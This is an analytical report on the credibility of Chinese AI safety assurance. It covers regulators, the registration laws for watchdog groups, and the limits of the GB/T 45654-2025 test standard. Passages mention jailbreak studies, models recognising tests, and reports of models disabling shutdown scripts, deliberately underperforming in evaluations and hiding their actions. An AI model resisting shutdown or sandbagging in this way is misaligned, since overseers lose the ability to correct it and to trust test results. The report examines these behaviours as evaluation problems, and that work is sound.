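# The credibility of AI safety assurance in China without independent civil society

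## Safety assurance, independence and the legal position of watchdog groups in China

AI safety assurance is the evidence and procedures meant to give someone other than the developer reason to believe that an AI system is acceptably safe. It includes test results, audits, certificates, regulatory approval and the documents that companies publish with a new model. Chinese companies such as DeepSeek and Alibaba build some of the world's most capable models, and people in many countries use them, so the credibility of this evidence matters well beyond China.

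In many industries, some of the evidence about a product's safety comes from consumer groups, reporters, academics and campaigners with no stake in the answer. Independent civil society here means groups, reporters and researchers who can investigate and publish without permission from the state or the developer. In China they have little legal room to do this. The bodies that write the AI safety standards, review AI services before launch and run most of the published tests belong to the state or answer to it.

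The Chinese word 安全 (*anquan*) means both safety and security, as DigiChina's *What do we know about China’s new AI safety institute?* (2025) points out. A Chinese test of a model's *anquan* may therefore concern leaked personal data or forbidden political content. It may leave out frontier risks, which are severe harms from the most capable models, such as help with cyberattacks or biological and chemical weapons, large-scale manipulation, and loss of human control.

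### Who gives the assurance

Auditors distinguish first-party, second-party and third-party assurance according to who does the checking.

The developer is the best-informed source on a system's safety because it holds the model, the training data and the internal test logs, and can test the system for months before anyone else sees it. But it also has the most to lose from a bad result, and it chooses which results to publish.

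Regulators and customers are outside the company but still have a stake. Regulators can demand documents and withhold approval, but their interests may differ from the public's. A ministry may have orders to help the industry grow, or an agency that has already approved a product may look careless if the product fails. A bank that buys a model will test whether it works in a bank, but has little reason to check whether it gives useful advice on nerve agents.

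An outside assessor does not share the developer's stake in the result. University laboratories, non-profit evaluators and journalists can do this work, though they usually have the least access to the system. Commercial auditors are harder to count as outsiders because the developer often pays them.

### What independence consists of

Testers of every kind call themselves independent, so it helps to divide independence into parts that a reader can check separately.

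Funding is the most familiar part of independence. A tester funded by developers' fees can lose clients by being strict, and one funded by a ministry's grant can lose the grant. Neither source of funding makes a result wrong, but each indicates the likely direction of any errors.

A testing body's independence also depends on who appoints its head and who can remove them, which is a problem outside China too. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities*, a mid-2026 comparison of the American and Chinese systems, describes a case at CAISI, the US government's centre for testing AI models. In April 2026 the White House pushed out CAISI's new head, Collin Burns, four days into the job because he had previously worked at the AI company Anthropic.

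The power to block publication can matter more than either. In June 2026, according to press reports that Asia Society cites, US officials told CAISI to pause publication of its evaluation reports while the government implemented a new executive order. A government can therefore stop its own testers from publishing in the United States as well as in China, but the two countries differ in who else can continue to publish.

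The consequences for testers who report bad news are the hardest part to observe. A tester might face none, lose a contract or a job, or be visited by the police. If someone keeps quiet because of these risks, there is no record of it.

Even an honest and fearless tester can find only what their access allows. In black-box testing, the weakest common form of access, the tester can only give a model inputs and observe its outputs. They cannot see its weights (the trained parameters that determine its behaviour), its training data or the company's internal records. Black-box tests can show that a model will do something dangerous, but they are much worse at showing that it won't, because a new prompt might succeed even after many others have failed.

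Many Chinese developers release open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, run and test. Outsiders can therefore study these models without the developer's consent, though open weights do not give them access to the training data or the incident log. Test results also depend on where the model runs. A company that hosts a model usually adds guardrails, which are filters and other protections that screen inputs and outputs, but downloaded weights do not include them. Testers can therefore correctly report that the same model refuses a request on the company's website but complies with it on their own computer.

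Testers with every level of access also face the problem that a model may recognise a test and behave differently during it. Researchers call this evaluation awareness, and it makes good behaviour in tests weaker evidence than it seems.

### The Chinese bodies and whom they answer to

The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) regulates the internet and reviews generative AI services before public launch, a procedure called filing. It works under a Communist Party body, the Central Cyberspace Affairs Commission. Zhuang Rongwen, who has headed CAC since 2018, also runs the commission's general office and is a deputy head of the Party's Propaganda Department. In Asia Society's view, this combination of roles ties AI regulation directly to the control of information. Elmgren and Guest's *Where's China's AI Safety Institute?* likewise describes CAC as both the country's online censorship office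 and a central AI regulator.

The Ministry of Industry and Information Technology (MIIT) promotes the AI industry and also sets technical standards for it. It answers to the State Council, China's cabinet, where Vice Premier Zhang Guoqing oversees industry.

National Technical Committee 260 on Cybersecurity (TC260) drafts the main AI safety standards. *Chinese AI Safety Institute Counterparts*, a survey by the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), explains that TC260 is part of China's official standards body. The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) strongly influences the committee's work. TC260 issued its AI Safety Governance Framework, the closest thing China has to an official list of frontier risks, under CAC's guidance.

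The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT) is a think tank inside MIIT that also tests models, so it answers to the ministry that promotes AI companies. It also works alongside those companies through its leading role in the Artificial Intelligence Industry Alliance.

Shanghai AI Lab is a government-backed research institute directed by Zhou Bowen. According to IAPS, its main purpose is to support the Chinese AI industry and produce technical breakthroughs. It also does a fair amount of safety research. The lab and CAICT are both state-affiliated institutes, meaning research or testing bodies that a Chinese government organ owns, supervises or mainly funds.

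The China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA) appeared in February 2025 as China's counterpart to other governments' AI safety institutes. It is a network of existing institutions, not a new agency, and DigiChina notes that all its members are subject to state supervision.

These bodies do not act as one. CAC and MIIT have different missions, and Elmgren and Guest describe institutes in Beijing and Shanghai competing for national status. Such rivalry could expose some mistakes. But Asia Society finds no Chinese body that both specialises in evaluating frontier risks and has the authority to act on its findings. Every superior in the chain of command also belongs to the same party-state.

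That chain tightened on 1 December 2026, when new regulations took effect on registering "public institutions" (事业单位), the legal form that government-founded universities and research institutes generally take. The official text, 新华社's *事业单位登记管理条例* (2026), lists comprehensively strengthening Party leadership over these institutions as its first purpose. 时代周报's *暂行28年的条例“转正”，新增11项内容* (2026), a newspaper's comparison with the interim rules of 1998, reports that public institutions employ more than 30 million people and that several departments now share supervision that one used to exercise alone.

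### Founding a watchdog group

China had about 878,700 registered non-profit organisations at the end of 2024, according to the International Center for Not-for-Profit Law (ICNL): some 380,000 membership associations, 489,000 social service organisations and 9,700 foundations. The government created or keeps close ties with many of them.

A watchdog group's first difficulty is finding a sponsor. Under the State Council's *Regulations on the Registration and Management of Social Organizations* (1998), the founders of an association need a sponsor's approval before they can apply to the civil affairs authorities for registration. The sponsor, often called the supervising unit, must be a government department or government-authorised organisation in the field where the group means to work. Lawyers call this dual management because the sponsor and the civil affairs authorities can each refuse.

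The sponsor still has duties after the group is founded. It checks the group's annual report before the registration authority sees it, receives an account of donations and how the group used them, and helps to investigate the group if it breaks the law. The authorities must also refuse an application when a similar association already exists in the same district and they see no need for another. This rule restricts watchdogs more than it seems to, because their purpose is to offer a second opinion.

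Over about fifteen years, local governments let some kinds of group register without a sponsor, and a 2018 national draft would have extended this to four categories, including science and technology associations. ICNL reports that the draft has stalled and that the Ministry of Civil Affairs left it out of its legislative agenda in June 2026. The sponsor rule remains in Article 3 of 国务院's *社会团体登记管理条例* (1998), as amended in 2016. A further revision in March 2026 mainly concerned the merger, liquidation and deregistration of associations, according to LexisNexis' *State Council to Revise Administrative Regulations on the Registration of Social Organizations* (2026).

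Some places allow associations to register directly, without a supervising unit. Beijing's template charter for associations, 北京市政府's *北京市社会团体章程示范文本*, includes an instruction for groups without a supervising unit to delete the clauses about one. Another clause commits the association to the overall leadership of the Communist Party and to setting up a Party organisation inside it, so a group could have no supervising unit and still be under Party leadership.

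民政部's *社会团体年度检查办法* (2025), in force since January 2026, requires the authorities to check an association's activities, personnel changes and sources of funds every year. The association must report on its Party work at the same time.

Founders might instead work within an existing association, for instance as an AI safety committee of a computing society. Rules in force since August 2026 also restrict this route. According to 央视网's *民政部：禁止社会团体设立四类分支机构* (2026), the parent association must ask its Party organisation for an opinion and get the consent of its supervising unit or the industry's administrator before its council votes on a new branch. The branch may not call itself a centre or a research institute. It needs the council's authorisation to accept donations, hold seminars or deal with foreigners, and the parent must dissolve it if it cooperates with an illegal organisation.

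China defines "illegal" social organisations broadly. Under the Ministry of Civil Affairs' *Measures for the Dissolution of Illegal Social Organizations* (2025), which took effect in May 2025, the term covers any body that operates as a social organisation without registering, and any that goes beyond preparatory work while it waits for approval (Luo, 2025, *Measures to Ban Illegal Social Organizations Issued*). A March 2021 notice had already called on companies, media, internet platforms and banks to keep away from such groups, according to ICNL. An unregistered watchdog would therefore have trouble finding a platform to publish its findings, even if the authorities did not shut it down.

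### Foreign groups and foreign money

An international organisation doing this work in China is governed by the National People's Congress' *中华人民共和国境外非政府组织境内活动管理法* (2016), usually known as the Overseas NGO Law, which has been in force since 1 January 2017. It covers foundations, social groups and think tanks from outside the mainland. The police handle registration, through the Ministry of Public Security and its provincial offices. The ministry was also the law's principal drafter, according to NPC Observer's *Foreign NGO Law*.

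A foreign group can operate lawfully in China in two ways. It can open a representative office if it has been active abroad for at least two years, obtains the approval of a Chinese sponsor and then registers with the police. *Navigating the Evolving Foreign NGO Regulatory Landscape in China* (2026), a guide by the law firm Morgan Lewis, describes finding a sponsor as a challenge in itself. Alternatively, the group can carry out temporary activities for up to a year with a Chinese partner, which must file the agreement, the budget and the source of the money with the police fifteen days in advance. The partner must be a state organ, a people's organisation, a public institution or a registered social organisation, so a company does not qualify.

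Overseas groups may not raise donations or, as a rule, recruit members in mainland China, and they may not finance anyone there unless they have registered or filed. Chinese citizens who knowingly take money from an unregistered overseas group face confiscation and, in serious cases, up to ten days of detention. ICNL concludes that Chinese groups can now receive foreign funds only if they register as social organisations, which shuts out the many small groups that had registered as businesses.

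Article 47 is the most worrying provision for a watchdog. It lets the police detain staff for up to fifteen days for, among other things, disseminating "harmful information that endangers national security or harms national interests". The law does not define harmful information. China's leaders treat AI as a matter of national strength, and an official could plausibly apply the phrase to a report that a leading Chinese model helps people build weapons. It is uncertain whether any official would, but a foreign group would have to plan for the possibility, since the ministry can also permanently bar the group from the country.

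The Chinese government tells its critics that such laws are normal. Beijing Review's *An Interpretation of China's Overseas NGO Management Law* describes the regulation of foreign groups as common practice in many countries and attributes much of the criticism to misunderstanding. Many countries do register foreign non-profits, but this defence does not address the features of the Chinese system that affect a watchdog, which are the role of the security police and the vague offence of harmful information.

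Two gaps in the law matter for AI. Article 53 places exchanges between foreign and Chinese universities, or between natural science and engineering institutes, under other state rules, so joint academic research on AI safety need not go through the police registry. The law also applies only to activities in the mainland, so a foreign laboratory that downloads a Chinese open-weight model and tests it in its own country does not need approval from the Chinese authorities.

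### The press

Article 35 of China's constitution grants freedom of speech, of the press and of association, but according to ICNL, special regulations give the authorities wide discretion to limit what particular organisations publish, especially where they see a threat to national security. Since Xi Jinping took office, the authorities have tightened ideological control over traditional media, social media platforms and universities, and the police have detained journalists, academics and bloggers. Hong Kong offers less protection than it once did. In February 2026, a court there sentenced the media owner Jimmy Lai to 20 years in prison on charges that included publishing seditious material.

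CAC both clears AI services for launch and has authority over online content. A reporter who found that an approved model was dangerous would therefore be writing about a decision by the agency that supervises the websites where the story would run.

### What a lawful AI watchdog would need

Suppose a few engineers in Beijing wanted to test Chinese models for frontier risks and publish the failures, naming the companies. To form a national association, they would need 50 individual members or 30 institutional ones, full-time staff, fixed premises and at least 100,000 yuan (about 14,000 US dollars), none of which is prohibitive.

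An AI watchdog would also need a sponsor, unless the local authorities let it register directly as a science and technology association. The sponsor must work in the same field, so the obvious candidates are MIIT, CAC, the science ministry and bodies under them. The watchdog would then be asking permission from the offices whose standards and approvals it hoped to check. Its charter would have to list testing and publication among its purposes, because the authorities can suspend or deregister an association that acts outside its stated scope. Its money would have to come from Chinese donors, many of them perhaps technology companies, or from foreign groups already on file with the police.

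Registration gives an association legal status and a bank account, but it does not require developers to share their model weights or logs. The engineers would therefore depend on open-weight releases, public chat services or whatever access companies chose to grant.

Watchdog groups could also avoid the association form. ICNL notes that many civil society groups register as businesses or attach themselves to a university or research institute. A company needs no sponsor, but it loses most access to foreign grants and has to earn revenue, quite possibly from the firms it would like to examine. A university centre offers salaries and a respectable name, but it answers to a Party committee and, since December 2026, has been subject to a stricter law on public institutions.

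### The scrutiny that exists

University researchers are the most productive source. *SafeMLRM*, an April 2025 paper by researchers in China and Singapore, including a professor at the University of Science and Technology of China, tested five open models that reason over both images and text. The team sent them dangerous requests and jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's safety training. According to Concordia AI's newsletter AI Safety in China, the reasoning models were 37.44 percent more likely to comply than the models they were built on, and one of the reasoning models was derived from Alibaba's Qwen2. Scholars at a Chinese state university thus published unfavourable safety results about a model with Chinese origins. However, the paper assessed a class of models and did not accuse any company of breaking a promise or any regulator of missing a problem.

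Concordia AI is one of a few private safety groups. It works closely with official institutions, including Shanghai AI Lab, and its criticism is polite but real. When Alibaba described its safety practices in April 2025, Concordia AI's newsletter praised the rare openness but said that the practices mostly served to comply with Chinese rules and that Alibaba's report did not discuss catastrophic risks.

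Chinese newspapers and trade media follow companies and regulation closely, within the limits described above. Users can also complain. Alibaba, for example, has a system for reporting harmful content on its Qwen platforms that combines automated detection with human reviewers. These complaints alert the company to bad answers, but outsiders learn nothing from them unless someone publishes them. In other fields, however, such as industrial pollution, public complaints have had measurable effects.

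Employees know more than any of these people, and the most interesting proposal for them is a whistleblower clause in a model AI law. A group of scholars led by Zhou Hui, of the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences, released the third version of the model law in March 2025. The clause, Article 70, would protect people who report major harms, security risks or violations of the law, and it names the deliberate distortion of security assessment results as an example. Companies would have to set up internal reporting systems, the government departments in charge of AI would have to open their own channels, and anyone who retaliated would face penalties. The proposal is an expert draft with no legal force. Its two channels lead to the employer and the state, and the newsletter's account mentions no protection for an employee who goes to a journalist.

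Some observers would say that all this amounts to a fair degree of scrutiny. Yu Keping, a well-known scholar of Chinese civil society quoted by ICNL, holds that groups have much more room to operate in practice than the law grants them. AI safety is also a subject the state favours. At a Politburo study session in April 2025, Xi Jinping called for systems of risk monitoring, early warning and emergency response. That February, a Party-run journal had published an essay by the international relations scholar Lu Chuanying urging the state to treat existential risk from AI as a matter of national security. When watchdogs' aims have suited it, the state has even given them legal powers. Since 2015, environmental groups registered with civil affairs offices at city level or above have been able to bring public-interest lawsuits.

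The opposing view is that each of these things exists because officials tolerate it, and that officials can stop tolerating it without changing any law. According to ICNL's history, for example, Yirenping was among the country's foremost anti-discrimination organisations until its offices closed in 2014 and 2015. In 2018 the police detained scores of workers protesting their dismissal from the Jasic company in Shenzhen, along with university graduates who had supported them. ICNL describes a two-track system in which groups that provide services get encouragement, while groups that criticise or press claims face surveillance and sometimes prison.

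Both descriptions seem right, but they apply to different kinds of statement. A Chinese researcher can say that AI is dangerous, that open models are easy to jailbreak, or that companies should disclose more. No law protects a group that says a particular company's approved model is unsafe and the regulator was wrong to pass it, and several laws could be used against that group. Because criticism is tolerated only selectively, the absence of a damning report on a model from Chinese groups is hard to interpret. The model may be sound, nobody may have examined it, or someone may have examined it and decided not to publish. A damning report that is published deserves more weight than usual, because the people behind it had good reasons to withhold it.

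## What the Chinese standards require a developer to prove

With so little outside criticism available, anyone asking whether a Chinese model is safe depends heavily on official standards. The main one is GB/T 45654-2025, which the Standardization Administration of China published in April 2025 as *Cybersecurity Technology* (2025) and which took effect on 1 November that year. It covers services that generate text, images, audio or video for the public, and sets rules for the training data, the model and how the service is run. Many of the rules include specific numbers, so a reader can work out how much a developer has shown by complying.

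### A recommended standard with official uses

"GB/T" marks a recommended national standard, which developers are not legally required to follow. The list of risks in Appendix A and the test methods in Appendix B are also labeled "for reference".

A developer that wants to launch a chatbot in China would be unwise to use a different test method from the one in the standard's appendices. The standard's introduction lists filing, CAC's review before public launch, among the things it supports. The main text requires a "qualified rate" of at least 90 percent, defines that rate as the share of sampled outputs that contain none of the 31 risks in Appendix A, and refers readers to Appendix B for the test. A company could propose another method, but it would have to persuade officials who already have this one.

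In *China's GenAI Content Security Standard*, an explainer of the May 2024 draft for the newsletter ChinaTalk, Bit Wise thought the standard might become binding in practice. Companies seeking approval submit their data-labelling rules, list of blocked keywords and test questions. Provincial CAC offices often expect higher scores than the standard requires. NetEase, a technology company that offers compliance services, recommends preparing 5,000 to 10,000 test questions rather than the standard's 2,000, and showing a refusal rate of 97 percent rather than 95.

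The standard's figures are minimums, and a model on the market may have done much better. Outsiders can't check, because the standard does not require a developer to publish its scores. The developer only has to give users the service's limitations, the personal information it collects and a summary of the models and algorithms behind it.

### The 31 risks

Appendix A sorts the risks into five groups, and Appendix B sets different minimums for each.

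| Group of risks | Number of risks | Keywords per risk | Test questions per risk | In the refusal test? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Violations of "socialist core values" | 8 | 200 | 50 | Yes |
| Discrimination | 9 | 100 | 50 | Yes |
| Commercial violations | 5 | No minimum | 20 | No |
| Violations of other people's rights | 7 | No minimum | 20 | No |
| Failures in specialised services | 2 | No minimum | 20 | No |

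The "socialist core values" group begins with incitement to subvert state power and ends with a catch-all for anything else the law prohibits. It also includes harm to the national image, separatism, terrorism, ethnic hatred, pornography and false information. Commercial violations include copyright infringement and leaked trade secrets. The group on other people's rights covers damage to someone's health, reputation or privacy. The last two risks, grossly inaccurate content and content too unreliable to help the user, apply to services such as medical information and psychological counselling.

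Much of this list would be uncontroversial in other countries. The minimums show that the drafters gave the most weight to political content, followed by discrimination.

### From training data to test questions

Before training, the standard requires a developer to check a random sample from each data source, such as a website or an open dataset. The developer may not collect from a source if more than 5 percent of the content is "illegal and unhealthy", which mainly means content with any of the 29 risks in the first four groups. After collection, the developer repeats the check and then filters all the data. In the reference tests, people inspect at least 4,000 items of each type of data, such as text or images, and at least 96 percent must be clean. Software inspects at least a tenth of the data, and at least 98 percent of that must be clean.

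These rules are hard to enforce. An evaluator assesses the choice of data sources by reading a sample of the developer's own records. Several Chinese lawyers told Bit Wise that the requirements on tracing data and protecting intellectual property were hard to enforce, and an anonymous tech worker in Beijing argued that companies could use forbidden data and conceal it. Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, which translated the final text in 2026, also doubts that the stricter measures can be enforced when Chinese companies compete so fiercely and release models so quickly.

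The developer also compiles a library of at least 10,000 keywords and updates it every week. The keywords help filter the training data, users' requests and the model's answers. The minimums for individual risks add up to only 2,500 keywords, and the developer chooses the rest.

The main test uses a bank of at least 2,000 questions, which the developer updates every month. The bank must cover all 31 risks, every language the service supports and every kind of content it generates. The minimum numbers of questions for each risk add up to 1,130. The developer draws at least 1,000 questions at random for people to mark and at least 1,000 for software to mark, and the model must reach a qualified rate of 90 percent on both sets.

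For a separate test of refusals, the developer writes at least 500 questions that the model should refuse and at least 500 that it should answer, then tests the model on 300 or more from each set. The model must refuse at least 95 percent of the forbidden questions and at most 5 percent of the permitted ones. The permitted questions have to cover subjects such as China's political system, history, ethnic groups and "heroic martyrs", so a model that refuses to discuss China at all can't pass.

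### What a pass mark of 90 percent allows

The standard sets no minimum score for any single risk, so a model can pass while failing every question on several risks. A developer could write exactly 2,000 questions, including the minimum of 50 each on ethnic hatred, gender discrimination and health-based discrimination. If its model answered all 150 of these unacceptably and the rest acceptably, it would score 1,850 out of 2,000, or 92.5 percent, and pass. It would still pass, with exactly 90 percent, if it also failed all 50 questions on a fourth such risk.

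This model would probably fail the refusal test. The test covers the same 17 political and discrimination risks, with at least 20 forbidden questions on each. If the model also answered all 60 forbidden questions on its three weak subjects, it would refuse only 440 of the 500 questions, or 88 percent, below the required 95 percent.

The other 14 risks have no such safeguard. A model could fail all 20 questions on each of the seven risks of violating other people's rights and the two risks of failure in specialised services, and still score 91 percent. Those failures would include every question on endangering people's health, leaking their personal information and giving grossly inaccurate medical advice.

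Failures in real models rarely follow such a neat pattern, but a developer that reports only an average does not show where its model fails. The qualified rate also treats every failure as equally serious, so a rude generalisation about accountants lowers the rate as much as advice on poisoning someone.

The standard defines model-generated content as the model's direct output, before any further processing. The 90 percent requirement therefore applies to the model without guardrails, which makes the test stricter in this respect than it looks. Users of the finished service should see fewer bad answers. The result would be useful to anyone who downloads an open-weight model, if developers published it.

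### What a sample of 1,000 can detect

A score from a sample only estimates the model's true qualified rate. If the true rate is 90 percent and a developer draws 1,000 questions at random from a large pool, the standard error is the square root of 0.9 × 0.1 / 1,000, or about 0.95 percentage points. A measured score of 90 percent is therefore compatible with a true rate of about 88 to 92 percent.

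A model with a true rate of 89 percent has about a 17 percent chance of passing one such test, and a model at 88 percent has about a 3 percent chance. A model at 91 percent has about a 12 percent chance of failing. The standard requires a pass from both the human markers and the software, so the 89 percent model would pass both about 3 percent of the time if the samples were independent and the markers agreed. However, the standard sets no limit on repeating the tests with new samples.

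A sample of 1,000 questions is large enough to distinguish a model that answers 87 percent of questions acceptably from one that answers 93 percent acceptably, but it is much weaker evidence about any single risk. If a developer draws the sample from a bank of 2,000 questions, a risk with 20 questions in the bank will contribute about ten. A model that gives harmful answers to one in ten questions about that risk still has a 35 percent chance of answering all ten acceptably.

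Rare failures are even harder to find. If a model fails dangerously once in 10,000 requests, a test of 1,000 questions has less than a 10 percent chance of triggering the failure, and one failure would lower the score by only a tenth of a percentage point. This is a serious limitation for frontier risks, where a single working answer could do enormous harm.

A bigger sample would fix these problems, but the developer would still write the questions and set the criteria for marking them, which is the largest problem. Developers can hire an outside agency to run the tests, but industry insiders told Bit Wise that almost none did. The draft also did not require red-teaming, in which testers try to trick a model into misbehaving. The final version mentions a bank of questions "capable of causing the target model to produce risky outputs", but only as an example of what developers may use in training.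 A model that handles direct questions well could pass and still misbehave when a user rephrases them.

### Weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control

None of the 31 risks is specifically about biological or chemical weapons, cyberattacks or loss of human control. An assessor could fit some dangerous answers into the list. For example, instructions for a nerve agent might count as promoting terrorism or endangering national security or someone's health. But the standard doesn't require any questions about nerve agents, and a developer could fill its terrorism quota with questions about propaganda.

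Marking answers is even less suited to assessing loss of control. Assessors can tell from an answer whether it is discriminatory, but not whether the model would copy itself to another server or resist being shut down. To find that out, they would have to give the model tools and a task and watch what it does.

An earlier technical document, TC260's *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (February 2024), did mention these dangers, and it formed the basis of the national standard. Its general provisions told companies to pay close attention to long-term risks, to be cautious about AI that might deceive humans, replicate itself or modify itself, and to focus on the possible use of AI to write malware or create biological or chemical weapons.

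The drafters removed this clause, which was the only place where the filing rules told developers to think about frontier risks. It was already missing from the May 2024 draft, as Bit Wise noticed, and the final standard has no general provisions and no equivalent elsewhere. Removing the clause made little practical difference because it had no test, threshold or list of questions, but the drafters could have added a test instead.

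### Who wrote the standard

The preface lists 41 drafting organisations: by a rough count, 23 companies, eight universities and ten state institutes and laboratories. The China Electronics Standardization Institute is listed first, followed by CNCERT, the national computer emergency response centre. A research institute of the Ministry of Public Security also took part. The companies include Alibaba, Baidu, Huawei, DeepSeek and MiniMax. DeepSeek was not among the drafters of the February 2024 document. No consumer group, campaign group or news organisation appears on either list.

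There is a good case for having the companies help write the standard. Their engineers know how models fail, what filters can catch and how much a test costs. If officials wrote the standard alone, they might set thresholds that nobody could meet, which would give developers a strong incentive to falsify their records. Companies also help write technical standards in many other industries and countries.

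The objection is that these companies helped decide what they would have to prove. They had an interest in a moderate pass mark, a question bank they write themselves and light disclosure requirements. Some drafters can also profit from the standard. A NetEase company is on the list of drafters, and NetEase offers help with compliance. China Media Project, which researches Chinese media, found that a key body in the drafting process had helped create a set of sample test questions, which was then marketed as a supplement to the standard.

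The changes between versions suggest that the companies got only some of what they wanted. In April 2024, an Alibaba article called for lighter controls on training data and more reliance on restricting outputs. The final standard kept the 5 percent limit on data sources and added detail on personal information and copyright. But the drafters dropped a rule that anyone building a service on another company's model must use one already on file with the regulator, which helped developers.

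The conflict of interest would matter less if someone on the committee had an opposing one. Universities and state institutes may have argued for stricter tests, but the published text doesn't record who argued for what. An outsider therefore can't tell whether 90 percent reflects a judgement about acceptable risk or a score most companies could already achieve.

### The AI safety working group

On 20 March 2026, TC260 announced a dedicated AI safety working group called WG9, according to AI Safety in China. Until then, a group that also dealt with subjects such as quantum computing had handled most of TC260's AI safety standards.

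Zhou Bowen, the director of Shanghai AI Lab, chairs the group. Its four vice-chairs are Zhang Zhen of CNCERT, Wei Kai of CAICT, Sheng Xiaobao of the Ministry of Public Security's Third Research Institute, and Hou Yuanwei of the China Information Technology Security Evaluation Center. None of them comes from a company, which reduces commercial conflicts of interest in the group's leadership. But all five leaders come from state-affiliated bodies, and one of these bodies, CAICT, tests the kinds of models that the group's standards will cover.

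At the group's first meeting on 31 March, Zhou called for it to anticipate frontier risks and explore ways for countries to recognise one another's test results. The priorities that TC260 published four days later were closer to everyday products: grading the risks of AI applications, assessing companies' security capabilities, human-like chat services, agents (AI systems that carry out tasks with tools), guardrails, and data protection. Work on agents and guardrails could address frontier risks, but the list has no item on weapons.

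The group met for the third time in July 2026, at Shanghai AI Lab. Sina's *重磅！六大领域 AI 安全标准即将公开征求意见* (2026) reported that safety standards for six sectors would soon go out for public comment. Outsiders can influence the text by commenting, but TC260 decides which suggestions to accept.

### The AI Safety Governance Framework

Most of TC260's thinking about frontier risks is in a separate document, the AI Safety Governance Framework, which it has published every September since 2024. The *AI Safety Governance Framework Version 1.0* (2024) aimed to build consensus among governments, companies, researchers, "civil organizations" and individuals. *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026), a Reuters report in The Straits Times, describes Version 1.0 as the first Chinese AI safety framework to include an explicit loss-of-control scenario. TC260 could not rule out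 that a future AI might obtain outside resources, replicate itself, become self-aware and compete with humans for control.

Version 2.0 (September 2025) went further on weapons. According to *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them* (Sheehan and Singer, 2025), a Carnegie Endowment analysis, it expressed concern that terrorists could use AI to obtain knowledge about nuclear, biological and chemical weapons. It recommended keeping sensitive data on these subjects out of training, which GB/T 45654-2025 doesn't do. For loss of control, it suggested circuit breakers and "one-click control" in extreme situations. It also discussed the danger that criminals could turn open-weight models into malicious ones, but did little more than call for better assessment.

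TC260 released version 3.0 of its AI safety governance framework on 14 September 2026, with contributions from two of CAC's research and technical bodies, according to Xinhua's *《人工智能安全治理框架3.0》发布* (2026). The new version focuses mainly on agents. TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026) lists attacks that agents carry out on their own and the spread of cyberattack tools to people with little skill. It also raises the possibility that AI systems will improve themselves faster than people can predict or control.

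Version 3.0 also casts doubt on the kind of test in the national standard. It describes reports of models that disabled shutdown scripts, and of models that recognised a test and then deliberately performed worse or hid what they had done. TC260 concludes that such behaviour poses new challenges for the validity of safety evaluations. A bank of direct questions does little to guard against models that recognise when they are being tested.

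The framework also acknowledges the need for outside scrutiny. It notes that outsiders have difficulty auditing the safety mechanisms of closed models, and it names "social supervision" (社会监督) alongside government regulation and industry self-discipline. But on the same page it calls promoting AI innovation the "first priority", and its general reference to social supervision gives watchdog groups no new rights.

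### Which of these documents bind anyone

The framework is guidance, so a developer can ignore it without breaking the law. Wen Yuheng, a law professor interviewed in China Daily's *Safety framework covering AI agent risks necessary* (2026), called version 3.0 a benchmark that regulators may follow. Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks* suggests that CAC uses the yearly updates to keep its influence over AI policy without rushing to issue new binding laws.

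Guidance can lead to firmer requirements. Four months after version 1.0, TC260 published a draft plan for the standards needed to implement it, and within about nine months some of those standards, on labelling AI-generated content, were in force. Ten days after version 2.0, TC260 invited organisations to help draft a standard for grading AI risks. Sheehan and Singer expect China to turn its framework into binding rules much faster than the United States does with its own voluntary framework. But so far the fastest progress has been on labelling, which has little to do with weapons or loss of control.

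| Document | Date | Legal force | Treatment of frontier risks |
|---|---|---|---|
| TC260 technical document | February 2024 | Not law; supported filing | One general clause, no test |
| GB/T 45654-2025 | In force November 2025 | Recommended; supports filing | No separate category |
| AI Safety Governance Framework 1.0 to 3.0 | September 2024, 2025 and 2026 | None | Extensive |
| Revised Cybersecurity Law, Article 20 | October 2025 | Law, but no new duties for developers | General support for risk monitoring |
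| Agent safety standard | Plan approved July 2026 | Mandatory once finished | Unauthorised and unintended actions; text not final |
| International guideline on generative AI risks | Announced November 2026 | None by itself | Deepfakes and model "poisoning" |

The revised Cybersecurity Law has the highest legal status of these documents but requires almost nothing of companies. Under its new Article 20, the state will support AI research, improve ethical guidelines and strengthen risk monitoring and safety oversight. The article is in a chapter on support and promotion, and AI Safety in China interprets it as a policy signal that creates no obligations for developers.

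TC260's September 2025 practice guide on AI emergencies is more concrete. It grades incidents into four levels and includes procedures for suspending a service and reporting to regulators. It counts a model sharing hacking techniques as a content safety incident, which supports a broader reading of the 31 risks. But it doesn't cover other dangerous kinds of misuse, such as help with weapons, or loss of control.

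The standard on AI agents could do the most to change what developers must prove, but it is still only a plan. In July 2026, Xinhua carried a report that China's standards authority had approved a plan for a mandatory national standard on agents offered to the public. CAC is in charge, and the lead drafters are the China Electronics Standardization Institute, CNCERT and China Mobile, which has its own AI business. The report lists the main dangers as leaked information, uncontrolled permissions, misuse of tools and departures from the user's intent, and says the standard is expected to provide a legal basis for market access and testing.

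China's announcement on AI standards in autumn 2026 was mostly about influence abroad. According to Xinhua's *China leads development of 78 international standards on AI* (2026), China's market regulator said on 24 November that the country had led work on 78 international AI standards, 49 of them for particular sectors such as smart cities and manufacturing. The regulator also described a guideline on generative AI risks, developed with several other countries, as the world's first proposal for an international standard on governing generative AI. International standards are voluntary unless a government or a contract makes them compulsory, so the announcement did not add to what Chinese developers must prove.

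### What "safety" means in these rules

Alex Colville of China Media Project argues that foreigners who think Chinese and Western ideas of AI safety are converging have misunderstood the Chinese rules. Ten of the 17 companies that signed a Chinese AI safety pledge in December 2024 had helped with the standards, so Colville takes the standards as a fair guide to what the pledge meant by "safety". In the standards' sample test questions, advocacy of human rights counts as a possible threat to state power, and Taiwan's democratisation counts as a threat to national unity.

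Colville also asked three Chinese models, in English, to recommend exchange programmes for preserving Uyghur culture. Models from Zhipu and DeepSeek replied with statements about the government's support for ethnic cultures and named no programmes. Alibaba's Qwen3 named some and added praise for official efforts. Three replies to one question are too few to measure how often this happens, but they show how a model could meet the standard and still be unhelpful, since a stock official answer would presumably not count as a refusal.

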